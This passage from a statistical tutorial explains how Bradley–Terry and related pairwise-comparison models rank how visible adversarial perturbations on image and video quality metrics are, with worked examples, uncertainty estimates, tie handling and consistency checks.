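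The condition depends on the votes only through each attack's total wins, so two tables with the same totals and the same number of trials for each pair give identical scores. If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as the ranking by wins. In such a design, the model adds the distances between attacks, expressed as probabilities.

### Computing the scores

In general no formula gives the solution directly, so a computer approaches it in steps. Writing the condition with strengths and solving for the *p*ᵢ in the numerator gives Zermelo's update:

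$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}/(p_i + p_j)}$$

The computer starts with any positive strengths, calculates the right-hand side, puts the results back in and repeats. Suppose all three strengths start at 1. Every sum *p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ is then 2, so the denominator is 20/2 + 20/2 = 20 for each attack. Updating all three at once gives 32/20 = 1.60 for A, 21/20 = 1.05 for B and 7/20 = 0.35 for C. The last two columns of the table below show the scores relative to C, calculated by dividing each strength by C's and taking the logarithm.

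| Pass | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.05 | 0.35 | 1.52 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 1.84 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 2.07 | 1.16 |

Hunter explains why this method works. The log-likelihood is awkward to maximize because the term −ln(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ) ties two strengths together. A logarithm curves downward, so it never rises above its tangent line. Replacing ln(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ) with its tangent at the current strengths therefore gives a simpler function that equals the log-likelihood at that point and never exceeds it elsewhere. Each strength can be optimized separately in this function, and its maximum is exactly Zermelo's update. Moving to that maximum therefore cannot lower the log-likelihood. If a best-fitting solution exists,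 repeated updates lead to it from any starting point.

The steps can be slow, though. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) analyses how fast this kind of update converges and proposes a quicker version. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, found a gain just by grouping the terms of the same condition differently:

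$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, p_j/(p_i + p_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(p_i + p_j)}$$

Newman's rule and Zermelo's give the same scores, but on simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Newman's needed 12 passes on average and Zermelo's about 1,270. On real data without ties, such as conflicts among monkeys and guesses of people's ages from photographs, Newman's rule was between 3 and 41 times faster.

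Newman updated the players' strengths one at a time, using each new value immediately. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) showed in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that Newman's rule can fail to converge if a program updates all the strengths together, particularly when the votes depart severely from the pattern the model assumes. In the three-attack example, the effect is milder. Newman's rule reaches 2.07 and 1.16 in four passes when it updates A, then B, then C. When it updates all three together, it reaches the same values, but no faster than Zermelo's rule.

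With three or seven attacks, any of these methods finishes in an instant. Newman notes that the fastest choice for small problems is typically Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the log-likelihood. Analysts can also use ordinary software for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Glickman (2026) explains in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* that each pair becomes one row of data, with 1 in the column of the first item, −1 in the column of the second and 0 elsewhere. The fitted weights are the scores. Speed starts to matter when every attacked picture gets its own score, or when an analyst refits the model thousands of times to measure uncertainty.

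### Only differences have meaning

Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the probabilities stay the same too. Scores of 2.07, 1.16 and 0 fit the votes exactly as well as scores of 7.07, 6.16 and 5. To get a single set of scores, the analyst has to fix the level by a convention. They can set one attack's score to 0, as with C above, or make the scores add up to 0, which turns the same fit into 0.99, 0.09 and −1.08.

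The second convention is the same as setting the geometric mean of the strengths to 1. Newman points out that each strength is then the odds of beating an average competitor. A's strength becomes 2.70, so A would win about 73% of votes against an imaginary attack with the average score. That average depends on which attacks the experimenter included, so adding a very crude fourth attack would raise A's score under this convention without changing how A looks.

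For the same reason, a score of zero doesn't mean that an attack is invisible, and scores from two studies have no common zero unless the studies share an item. If raters also vote on the unaltered original, its score is a natural choice for zero. Each attack's score then indicates how often raters prefer that attack to the original.

### Votes must connect the attacks

An incomplete design can rank attacks that no rater saw side by side, provided a chain of comparisons links all the attacks. Without that chain, the analyst could shift the scores of an unconnected group without changing how well the model fits the votes. Suppose the experimenter had never run the 20 trials between A and C. The remaining votes give odds of 14 to 6 for A over B and 15 to 5 for B over C. Multiplying them gives 7 to 1 for A over C, or 87.5%, which is close to the 90% of votes that A won in the actual trials.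 This prediction relies entirely on the model's assumption that all the attacks lie on a single line, and the remaining votes offer no way to test it.

For the likelihood to have a maximum, however one divides the items into two groups, each group must win at least one vote against the other. Hunter gives this full condition, which L. R. Ford published in 1957. It is stricter than requiring that trials connect all the items. If one group wins every vote between the groups, each doubling of its members' strengths makes the data more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum.

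### An attack that never wins

This can easily happen in a study of attacks, because one crude method may look so bad that nobody ever prefers it. Glickman gives the example of two players, one of whom has won all five of their games. If *q* is that player's chance of winning a game, the probability of winning all five is *q*⁵, which is largest at *q* = 1. The model gives a probability of 1 only if the difference in scores is infinite. Yet, as Glickman writes, five games aren't enough to justify concluding that the other player can never win.

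Suppose C had lost all 40 of its trials, while A and B still split 14 to 6. The fitting software would keep lowering C's score until it reached its stopping rule. It might report something like −15 or −25, depending on that rule, but the number would not be a measurement. The difference between A and B would still be finite and usable. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a procedure based on graph theory for completing the analysis in such cases, even though some of the estimates don't exist.

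The more common remedy is regularisation, which adds a mild pull towards equal scores. A ridge penalty subtracts λ times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood, so the model gives extreme scores only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Glickman proposes two alternatives that add invented votes. One gives every pair of items δ extra wins in each direction, where δ may be a fraction. The other gives every item ρ wins and ρ losses against a "phantom player" with a fixed score of 0. All three methods have nearly the same effect when the scores are close together. The phantom player pulls extreme scores less strongly than a ridge penalty does, because its penalty grows roughly in proportion to the size of the score, while the ridge penalty grows with the square.

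One advantage of invented votes is that the analyst can choose their number by deciding how likely the next rater is to agree if A beats B in a single trial and nothing else is known. With δ extra votes each way, the estimated probability that the next rater also picks A is (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ). An analyst who thinks a single vote justifies only 75% would set δ to 0.5, while 99% corresponds to a δ of 1/98.

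Regularisation can also take the form of a prior, a probability distribution for the scores representing what the analyst believes before seeing any votes. Newman assumes that an item's chance of beating an average competitor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as giving each item one invented win and one invented loss against that competitor, which matches Glickman's phantom player with ρ = 1. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, judged several priors for rating sports teams by four requirements, including treating all teams alike and staying the same when a team is removed. Normal and generalised logistic distributions on the logarithms of the strengths were the two families of priors that satisfied the requirements.

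With ρ = 1, the scores from the original votes move only slightly, from 2.07 and 1.16 to about 1.96 and 1.10. In the version where C never wins, the same prior puts A about 4.2 above C. Lowering ρ to 0.1 widens that gap to about 6.5 with the same votes. The gap between A and B hardly changes, from 0.77 at ρ = 1 to 0.84 at ρ = 0.1. So the votes show that C looks worse than the others, but the prior largely determines how much worse. A paper that reports a finite score for an attack that never won should state how it regularised the fit.

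An analyst can choose δ, ρ or λ by cross-validation rather than by judgement, fitting the model to part of the votes with various settings and keeping the setting that best predicts the rest. Glickman warns that a small or very one-sided set of votes may contain too little information to choose a stable value this way. Many studies of attacks have votes like this, so a fixed, stated value seems safer for them.

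### "Can't choose" answers

The basic model doesn't allow for a rater who sees no difference. In *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Video Quality Enhancement for Video Conferencing* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, people compared clips on a five-point scale whose middle grade meant no preference. The experimenter can drop such answers, split them between the two items or extend the model to predict them, and the choice can change the scores considerably.

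Suppose 20 more raters had compared A with B, and all had answered "can't choose". For that pair alone there would be 14 votes for A, 6 for B and 20 ties.

| Treatment | Fitted lead of A over B |
|---|---|
| Drop the ties (14 to 6) | 0.85 |
| Count each tie as half a win for both (24 to 16) | 0.41 |
| Davidson's model | 0.85 |
| Rao and Kupper's model | 0.56 |

Dropping the ties limits the result to raters who had a preference. A won 70% of their votes, but the score doesn't show that half of all raters couldn't choose. Dropping ties can also make two nearly identical attacks look as different as two that everyone can tell apart. Counting each tie as half a win for each attack, as chess ratings do, keeps the undecided raters in the count and pulls the scores together. This makes sense if you regard a tie as evidence that the attacks look alike. But the model is then fitted to half-wins as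 if they came from real choices, so its probabilities no longer describe how often raters actually pick A.

The two extended models predict ties as a third outcome. Hunter describes both. In the model of Rao and Kupper (1967), a rater forms an uncertain impression of the difference between the two attacks and declares a tie if it is smaller than some threshold. With a threshold parameter θ greater than 1, the probabilities are

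$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + \theta p_j}, \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{p_j}{\theta p_i + p_j}$$

and a tie takes up the remainder. Davidson (1970) instead made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) : P(j \text{ wins}) : P(\text{tie}) = p_i : p_j : \theta\sqrt{p_i p_j}$$

In both models, ties are most common between evenly matched attacks. Fitting estimates θ and the strengths together, so each pair's share of ties helps determine the attacks' scores. If raters often can't choose between A and B but almost always can between A and C, that is evidence that A and B are close, and dropping the ties would discard it. Fitting Davidson's model makes each attack's observed wins plus half its observed ties equal its expected wins plus half its expected ties. Because ties count as half-wins on both sides of this equation, the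 scores don't shrink as they do when an analyst enters ties as half-wins in the basic model.

For the single pair above, both models reproduce the votes exactly, at 35% for A, 15% for B and 50% ties. They give different predictions for how the undecided raters would have voted if they had to choose. Removing the threshold from Rao and Kupper's model gives A about 64% of all votes, while removing the tie option from Davidson's model gives A 70%. The counts from this pair can't show which prediction is right, but a trial without the "can't choose" button could.

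According to Hunter, each of these models has a unique best fit if the votes meet Ford's condition and include at least one tie. Logistic regression software can't fit them, so they need their own update rules. Newman adapted the faster rule to Davidson's model, and on simulated data it took 27 passes instead of about 1,130. All four treatments give similar scores when ties are rare. If ties are common, experimenters should report the number for each pair, whichever treatment they use.

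A further parameter can account for raters who favour one side of the screen. Sports statisticians use it for home advantage, multiplying the home team's strength by a factor θ. In image trials, the "home" attack would be the one on the left, or the clip that plays first. If θ were 1.2, the left-hand version would win about 55% of votes between two equally visible attacks. Random placement still leaves the estimated preferences slightly too weak, and estimating θ corrects this too.

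### How certain the scores are

Sixty votes can't determine the scores precisely. The standard way to estimate their uncertainty starts from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. The flatter the peak, the more the scores can change without making the votes much less probable, so the less precise the estimates are.

Each pair contributes *n*ᵢⱼ*P*(1 − *P*) to the curvature, where *P* is the fitted probability that the first attack wins. This is 4.10 for A against B, 1.99 for A against C and 3.63 for B against C. The lopsided pair contributes least, since its outcome was the most predictable. With C fixed at 0, these numbers form the information matrix for the scores of A and B, and its inverse contains their estimated variances and covariance:

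$$I = \begin{pmatrix} 6.09 & -4.10 \\ -4.10 & 7.73 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.255 & 0.136 \\ 0.136 & 0.201 \end{pmatrix}$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is 0.51 for A and 0.45 for B. The difference between A and B has a variance of 0.255 + 0.201 − 2 × 0.136, so its standard error is 0.43. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate.

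| Difference | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | As a share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.06 to 1.75 | 52% to 85% |
| A minus C | 2.07 | 0.51 | 1.08 to 3.06 | 75% to 96% |
| B minus C | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.28 to 2.04 | 57% to 89% |

The interval for the difference between A and B only just excludes zero, so the votes favour A, even though the intervals for the two scores, both measured from C, overlap a great deal. Both scores include the uncertainty about C, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. Readers who judge a chart of scores by whether the error bars overlap can therefore miss a real difference. The table also shows that fitting all the pairs together narrows the interval for the difference, because the votes against C add indirect evidence about A and B. The 20 direct votes between A and B alone would give a standard error of 0.49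 and an interval from −0.11 to 1.80, which includes zero.

Error bars on single scores also depend on how the zero is chosen. With C fixed at 0, C has no uncertainty and A has a standard error of 0.51. If the scores sum to zero instead, the standard errors are about 0.28 for A and C and 0.24 for B. The standard errors of the differences between scores are the same either way. The choice of reference can make the error bars on single scores misleading. In Hunter's example, which fits an extension of the model to 36 car races, the driver whose score was fixed at 0 had entered only one race. Drivers who had entered all 36 still had standard errors of about 1.05, and much of that must come from the uncertainty in the reference driver's score.

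Jain and colleagues published 95% intervals with their Bradley–Terry scores, which came from 270,000 comparisons. When two entries didn't differ significantly, the researchers broke the tie with a computed quality score. In a study of attacks on quality metrics, giving both entries the same rank would be safer, because the attacks can distort computed scores.

The information matrix relies on an approximation that works best with many votes per pair. Another way to estimate uncertainty is resampling, or the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with replacement, so that some votes appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then refits the model and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the fitted differences serves as the interval. The parametric bootstrap follows the same steps but generates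 the new votes from the fitted probabilities.

Both the formula and this simple resampling treat the votes as independent. They aren't if each rater casts several, since someone who dislikes grain will tend to vote against the same attacks. The usual solution is to resample whole raters instead of single votes, keeping each person's votes together. In a study like that of Shumitskaya and colleagues, where every rater judged ten real pairs, this would often give wider and more accurate intervals. Votes on the same picture also tend to be similar, and resampling whole pictures accounts for that.

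Hunter pointed out that in the parametric version, some of the simulated sets of votes will break Ford's condition and have infinite scores. For the three attacks, C would lose all 40 of its trials in about one simulated set in 2,500, so this would almost certainly happen at least once in 10,000 sets. With only ten trials per pair, it would happen in about one set in 50. Leaving those sets out would make C's score look more certain than it is. Hunter suggested giving every item a tiny fraction of a win against every other, but said nobody yet knew how this would affect the estimates. Glickman's δ is a worked-out form of the same idea.

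Glickman notes that the usual standard errors for regularised scores are calculated as if the amount of regularisation were fixed. If the analyst chose it by cross-validation, a bootstrap should repeat the cross-validation on every resampled set of votes. Otherwise, the intervals will leave out part of the uncertainty.

### Thurstone's normal model

Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927, and Frederick Mosteller developed it in 1951. It replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution, Φ:

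$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \Phi(s_i - s_j)$$

One can model a rater's impression of each attack as varying from moment to moment around a fixed value, following a bell curve, with the rater picking whichever attack seems better at the time. This becomes the Bradley–Terry model if the difference between the two impressions instead follows a logistic distribution, which has slightly heavier tails.

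*Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes the two models as "quite similar in practice". For the three attacks, with C at 0, Thurstone's model gives A about 1.24 and B about 0.70. It predicts 71%, 89% and 76% for the three pairs, the same as Bradley–Terry to the nearest percent. Its scores are smaller by a factor of about 1.7 because the two curves have different units. Anyone comparing scores between papers should therefore check which model produced them, or first convert the score differences into percentages of votes. An attack that loses every vote has no finite score in either model.

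## What a Bradley–Terry score can and cannot say about visibility

Bradley–Terry scores depend only on how raters chose between the attacks, so they can be identical whether every attack in a study plainly damages the picture or all of them are very weak. The attack ranked first may therefore still do plain damage, and the one ranked last may be hard to see. In the earlier example, A could lead B and C whether its changes were invisible or covered the whole sky in grain.

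Two images can have similar scores and still look different. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, give the example of a blurred copy and a noisy copy of one picture, which people may find equally bad although anyone can tell them apart. Researchers often report pairwise results in just-noticeable differences (JNDs). One JND is the gap between scores at which 75% of raters choose the same item, which is 1.10 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk prefer the name "just-objectionable difference" because the raters judge quality, not whether they can see a difference.

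### The original as an anchor

Including the unaltered original among the compared images, unlabeled and with its score set to 0, can help distinguish a study of weak attacks from a study of strong ones. The two invented studies below have the same gaps between the attacks' scores.

| Item | Score in study 1 | Raters who prefer the original | Score in study 2 | Raters who prefer the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
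| Original | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| A | −0.2 | 55% | −3.0 | 95% |
| B | −1.1 | 75% | −3.9 | 98% |
| C | −2.3 | 91% | −5.1 | 99% |

Only comparisons with the original image distinguish these two studies, by showing that the best attack in study 2 does worse against the original than the worst attack in study 1.

Large gaps such as those in study 2 are hard to measure. If 95% of raters prefer the original to A, the original will win 27 votes out of 27 about one time in four, and a unanimous vote puts no upper limit on the gap. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise choosing items similar enough that raters sometimes disagree. An experimenter could therefore add weaker versions of the attacks to fill the gap between the original and the full-strength attacks.

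An attack can also beat an unlabelled original by changing it in a way people like. Sneyers, Ben Baruch and Vaxman, in *AIC-3 Contribution from Cloudinary*, discuss an earlier compression study that included a digital artwork with deliberate noise. One compression method smoothed the noise away, and they suspect that participants, who never saw the original, thought the smoother copy looked better.

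Showing people the original and asking which of two attacked versions is closer to it avoids this problem. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) presents a method that uses Thurstone's model to turn such answers into scores in JND units.

### When an attack is "as good as the original"

If 12 of 20 raters prefer the original to an attacked image, the difference from an even split isn't significant, but a study this small could miss even a strong preference. To claim that the two images are equally good, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. Before the trials, the experimenter chooses a margin within which a preference is too small to matter. A reasonable margin is 45% to 55% of raters choosing the original. The experimenter then tests whether the data rule out both a share of 45% or less and a share of 55% or more. At the usual 5% level, this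 means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

| Votes | Votes for the original | 90% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Equivalent within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 (60%) | 42% to 78% | No | No |
| 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 47% to 53% | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1,060 (53%) | 51% to 55% | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, raters do prefer the original, but by less than the experimenter decided would matter. (Before rounding, the interval ends at 54.8%.)

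Showing equivalence within this margin takes at least 271 votes, even if they split exactly evenly. If raters truly have no preference, an 80% chance of showing it takes about 860 votes. Both figures assume independent votes. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the margin is 0.2 either side of the original. Fazlija and colleagues also use a tolerance of 0.2, but in rating points, so the two are not comparable.

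An attacked image can equal the original in rated quality and still look different, since raters may all see the change but split evenly on which image is better. Showing that people don't notice the change requires a detection test.

### Measuring a detection threshold

Zhang and colleagues ran detection tests in their 2022 experiment on attacks against no-reference quality metrics. They started from twelve photographs, some of them already blurred, noisy or compressed, and looked for altered versions that changed the metric's score a great deal while staying close to the starting image:

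$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[-D(x, x_0) + \lambda\,(f(x) - q_0)^2\big]$$

Here *x*₀ is the starting image, *q*₀ the average human rating of it, *f* the metric under attack and *D* a full-reference measure of distance. Raising λ gives more weight to changing the score, so the perturbation usually becomes easier to see. The experiment combined four attacked metrics with four measures for *D* (the L∞ norm, SSIM, LPIPS and a learned metric called DISTS) and 32 values of λ, which made 6,144 altered images from twelve photographs.

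Fifteen people viewed the images on a 24-inch monitor from twice the screen's height. In each trial they saw an altered image and its starting image for one second each, in random order, with half a second of grey between them. They then said whether the two looked different. Zhang and colleagues counted an image as below the JND if people failed to tell it from the starting image 75% of the time. From each set of 32, they kept the image below the JND that changed the metric's score the most, which left 192 images.

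They tested every strength because visibility did not always rise with λ. The usual staircase method makes a change stronger or weaker after each answer until it settles near the threshold of visibility, so it relies on visibility rising steadily with λ.

The attacks sharply reduced all four metrics' agreement with human ratings. Before the attacks, the rank correlation between each metric's scores and human ratings was at least 0.90, where 1 means the two orders agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Adding the twelve altered images to the twelve starting ones lowered the correlation to between −0.18 and 0.24, depending on the metric and the distance measure. Nearly all of the pixel changes were smaller than four levels out of 255. Images altered to attack one metric affected the others much less, and their correlations stayed between 0.61 and 0.98.

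A pairwise ranking could not have shown that perturbations this hard to notice can do so much damage. However, "below the JND" is a weaker claim than "invisible", because up to a quarter of the answers for such an image could be "different", and the grey interval prevented people from detecting changes as flicker. Every trial paired an altered image with its starting image, so the trials also didn't measure how often people would report a difference between identical images.

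Keeping the most damaging image from each set favours images that passed by luck. If each person judged each image once, an image that a third of viewers would notice had about a 21% chance of passing. Showing the 192 selected images to new viewers would correct for this.

A study could rank all the attacks by pairwise comparison, then run a detection test on the few ranked least visible to find out which ones escape notice.

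### Joining relative and absolute judgements

Sneyers and colleagues combined pairwise votes with absolute ratings in a much larger study. Their dataset, CID22, comes from the image-services company Cloudinary and contains 250 original photographs and graphics, along with 21,903 compressed copies. None of the copies are adversarial attacks, but the method would work for attacks too.

In the pairwise part, participants saw the original on the left, switched between two compressed versions on the right, and chose the better one or "I can't choose". This gave about 1.07 million votes. The researchers fitted scores separately for each original and rescaled them so that the worst version got 0 and the best got 1. A score of 0.5 therefore can't be compared across originals.

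To put the scores on a common scale, the researchers chose ten compressed copies of each original as anchors. Other participants switched between an anchor and its original and rated the anchor from 0 to 10, where 7 meant no visible artifacts and 9 meant no visible difference. Some unknowingly rated the original itself. After correcting for strict and lenient raters, the researchers multiplied the average ratings by ten. The originals averaged 88.3 out of 100, so an image that scores in the high eighties looks about as good as an unaltered one.

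The remaining copies received their absolute scores by interpolation between anchors. For example, if two neighbouring anchors have relative scores of 0.4 and 0.6 and ratings of 60 and 72, a copy with a relative score of 0.5 gets 66.

Sneyers and colleagues assumed that the best copy of each picture, at the top of the scale, was indistinguishable from the original. That is reasonable for very light compression, but the best of several attacks may still be plainly visible. They suggest including the original in the pairwise trials when this assumption is doubtful, as it nearly always is for attacks.

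Ratings and pairwise votes sometimes conflicted. For one photograph, raters gave a detailed copy 69.0 and a smoother one 59.3, but most pairwise votes went to the smoother copy. Sneyers and colleagues suspect that people comparing the two copies judged which was more pleasant and paid little attention to the original. They gave the ratings priority by adding invented votes to the pairwise data.

They also added 200 invented votes for each pair of copies made by the same encoder, to force the larger file to score at least as well as the smaller one. Removing these votes changed the final scores by 7.2 points on average. An equivalent rule for attacks would force a stronger version of an attack to score no better than a weaker one, which is risky given the exceptions that Zhang and colleagues found.

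### Visibility may have more than one dimension

All these methods place the attacks on a single scale. Suppose A and B add grain, B slightly more than A, while C adds a colour cast. Raters can easily tell which of two grainy images has less grain, but choosing between grain and a colour cast is a matter of taste. With 100 votes per pair, the results might be as follows.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted by Bradley–Terry |
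|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 78% |
| A over C | 55% | 67% |
| B over C | 50% | 38% |

The fitted scores understate the preference for A over B and invent a preference for C over B. An analyst can check for this by comparing observed and expected wins in every pair:

$$X^2 = \sum_{i<j} \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{n_{ij}P_{ij}(1 - P_{ij})}$$

If the model is right, *X*² should roughly equal the number of pairs minus the number of free scores. That difference is 3 − 2 = 1 here and 21 − 6 = 15 for seven attacks. *X*² is actually about 22.6 here, far above 3.84, which it would exceed only 5% of the time if the model were right. For the 60 votes in the earlier example, it was 0.06.

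When the fit is this poor, the experimenter can publish the vote shares for each pair or run separate trials on grain and colour. The experimenter can also fit a model with several dimensions, though Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn that its results are harder to interpret.

### Preferences can run in circles

The Bradley–Terry model implies stochastic transitivity. In the weak form, if most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most also prefer A to C. The strong form also requires the majority for A over C to be at least as large as either of the other two. The grain example satisfies the weak form but not the strong one, because 90% prefer A to B and only 55% prefer A to C.

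Even the weak form can fail when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the attacks A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The model gives all three attacks the same score, so a reader would conclude that raters had no preferences.

The usual check counts circular triads, which are sets of three items with preferences that run in a circle. If a rater has judged every pair of *n* attacks and chosen attack *i* in *p*ᵢ of them, the number of circular triads is

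$$c = \frac{n(n^2 - 1)}{24} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(p_i - \frac{n-1}{2}\Big)^2$$

This formula appears in *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020). If a rater compares seven attacks and they win 6, 5, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0 comparisons, the rater has 14 − 13 = 1 circular triad. The maximum for seven items is 14, so the coefficient of consistency, 1 − *c*/*c*_max, is about 0.93. A rater choosing at random would average 8.75 circular triads. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of label positions, uses this kind of random benchmark for each participant.

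Calculating the coefficient requires each rater to judge every pair, which for seven attacks means 21 trials on the same picture. If each person judges only ten pairs, the analyst can count circles only in the majority votes. Some circles will arise by chance, since three equally visible attacks produce one a quarter of the time. The majorities can also hide a split like the one above, so the analyst should look at individual raters where possible.

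If a circle persists as votes accumulate, the attacks in it should share a rank. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) checks for circular triads and also tests repeatability by counting the pairs that change order between two independent runs. An experimenter with only one set of votes can approximate the repeatability test by randomly splitting the raters into two halves and ranking the attacks separately for each half.

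### Votes from the same person

Suppose ten people each compare A with B on twenty pictures, and eight always choose A while two always choose B. A gets 160 of 200 votes, or 80%. Because each person's twenty votes are the same, the study has only ten independent answers, and the standard error is 12.6 percentage points. Treating all 200 votes as independent would understate it as 2.8 points.

If resampling whole raters gives a much wider interval than resampling single votes, the votes are not independent. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, who resample by rater, found in simulations that their intervals are right on average. With few raters, though, a single study's interval can be much too wide or too narrow.

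The alternative is to model the dependence. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) reviews models with random effects, which let each rater's preferences vary around the group's. These models can allow for correlation between a rater's votes on pairs that share an item. They need more data because they have more parameters to estimate.

### Raters who see different things

A pooled Bradley–Terry score may not describe any group of raters accurately. For example, half of the raters might have good monitors and choose A over B 95% of the time, while the other half use phones, see no difference and split evenly. The pooled share for A is then 72.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.97 in score, although A's lead is 2.94 among people with good monitors and zero among people with phones.

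Recording screen size lets the analyst fit the groups separately. Where the cause is unknown, each rater *r* can have a sensitivity *a*ᵣ that multiplies the differences between scores:

$$P_r(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_r(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The model can give each rater a sensitivity, which is near zero for someone who sees no differences between the attacks. A single set of scores then works only if raters agree on the order of the attacks and differ only in how clearly they see it. If some raters are bothered more by grain and others by colour, each group needs its own set of scores.

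Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk find unusual raters by calculating how probable each person's votes are given everyone else's. In a study with 18 observers, one scored 2.72, above the customary warning level of 1.5. They found that this person differed from the others on three of the items but otherwise voted similarly, and saw no reason to remove the votes.

Sneyers and colleagues discarded data more freely, removing 14.7% of pairwise sessions because the rater disagreed too often with the average vote, in addition to those that failed attention checks. Skipping this step, along with their similar screening of the ratings and their correction for strict and lenient raters, changed the final scores by only 1.1 points out of 100 on average. In a study of visibility, an unusual rater may simply have better eyesight, so this kind of screening offers little benefit for the risk of discarding valid judgments.

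### One ranking for all images

Attack A might beat B by 80% to 20% on clear skies and lose by the same margin on foliage. If half of the test images show skies and the rest show foliage, the pooled votes split evenly. If two-thirds show skies, A wins 60% of the votes. The winner then depends on which photographs the experimenter chose, and adding raters would only make the result look more certain.

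To check for this, the analyst can fit separate scores for each image and compare the log-likelihood with that of a single ranking. With seven attacks and twelve images, the separate fits have 72 free scores and the single ranking has 6. If one ranking suits every image, twice the gain in log-likelihood should exceed about 86 only 5% of the time, provided that the votes are independent and each pair has enough of them.

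Fitting each image separately gives noisy scores. With 27 votes per pair on each image, an even split has a standard error of almost ten percentage points, so some reversals will be due to chance. Random effects for images reduce this noise by pulling each image's scores towards the overall ranking. When the aim is to describe images in general, the analyst should resample images as well as raters, because twelve images are a small sample no matter how many people vote on them.

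### How few votes can change a ranking

Even when all the assumptions hold, the order of closely matched attacks can depend on a few votes. In *Perturbation Sensitivity of Maximum-Likelihood Pairwise Ranking in Computational Decision Systems*, Yao, Zheng and Long (2026) altered small shares of the votes in two datasets and measured how far a chosen item moved in the ranking. The average shifts below come from five runs of a search that picks the most effective changes one at a time.

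| Share of votes altered | Real data, 100 items | Simulated Bradley–Terry data, 30 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 places | 0 |
| 0.02% | 2 places | 0 |
| 0.05% | 5 places | 0 |
| 0.10% | 14 places | 1 place |

On the real data, altering votes at random moved the item about as far as the targeted search did, 14.8 places at the largest share of altered votes. Yao and colleagues conclude that sensitivity depends heavily on the data, and they caution that their tests rely substantially on simulated data and assume a manipulator who can see the votes. The size of the shifts doesn't carry over to a ranking of seven attacks, where an attack can move at most six places.

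In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top language model on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbot answers. In both votes, the language model that moved up to first place had lost to one ranked below fortieth. Losses like these lower a score the most because the fitted probability of winning was so high. In a study of attacks, an inattentive rater who picks the crudest attack over the cleanest as less visible would cast the same kind of vote.

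On MT-bench, a smaller set of votes with carefully written questions and expert judges, changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of the 3,355 votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues found that rankings were more fragile when scores were close.

Robustness to removed votes is different from precision. In the earlier example with 60 votes, reversing the order of A and B requires removing at least 12 votes, a fifth of the total, yet the 95% interval for A's lead runs from almost zero to 1.75. A study with thousands of votes can have much narrower intervals, but two nearly equal attacks in it may still be only three wins apart. If every pair was compared equally often, two raters switching their votes on that pair from the higher-ranked attack to the other would reverse the order.

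## A ranked comparison in full: seven attacks on a video-quality model

The study by Shumitskaya and colleagues ranks seven attacks on PaQ-2-PiQ, a no-reference quality metric. Raters watched three-second clips rather than still images, so their votes reflect flicker as well as the look of single frames. PaQ-2-PiQ scores each frame separately, and a clip's score is the average over its frames.

### The attacks

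Each attack had one step per frame to raise the score. The attacks differ mainly in where they put the change.

| Attack | Where the change goes |
|---|---|
| FGSM | Every pixel value changes by the same amount |
| NVW | Larger changes where neighbouring pixels vary more |
| Korhonen and You | Larger changes where an edge-detecting filter responds |
| AdvJND | Larger changes where a formula predicts that people will notice less |
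| UAP | One pattern, prepared in advance, for every frame |
| FACPA | A pattern from a network trained in advance |
| IOI | Fine detail only, and mostly in areas with local contrast |

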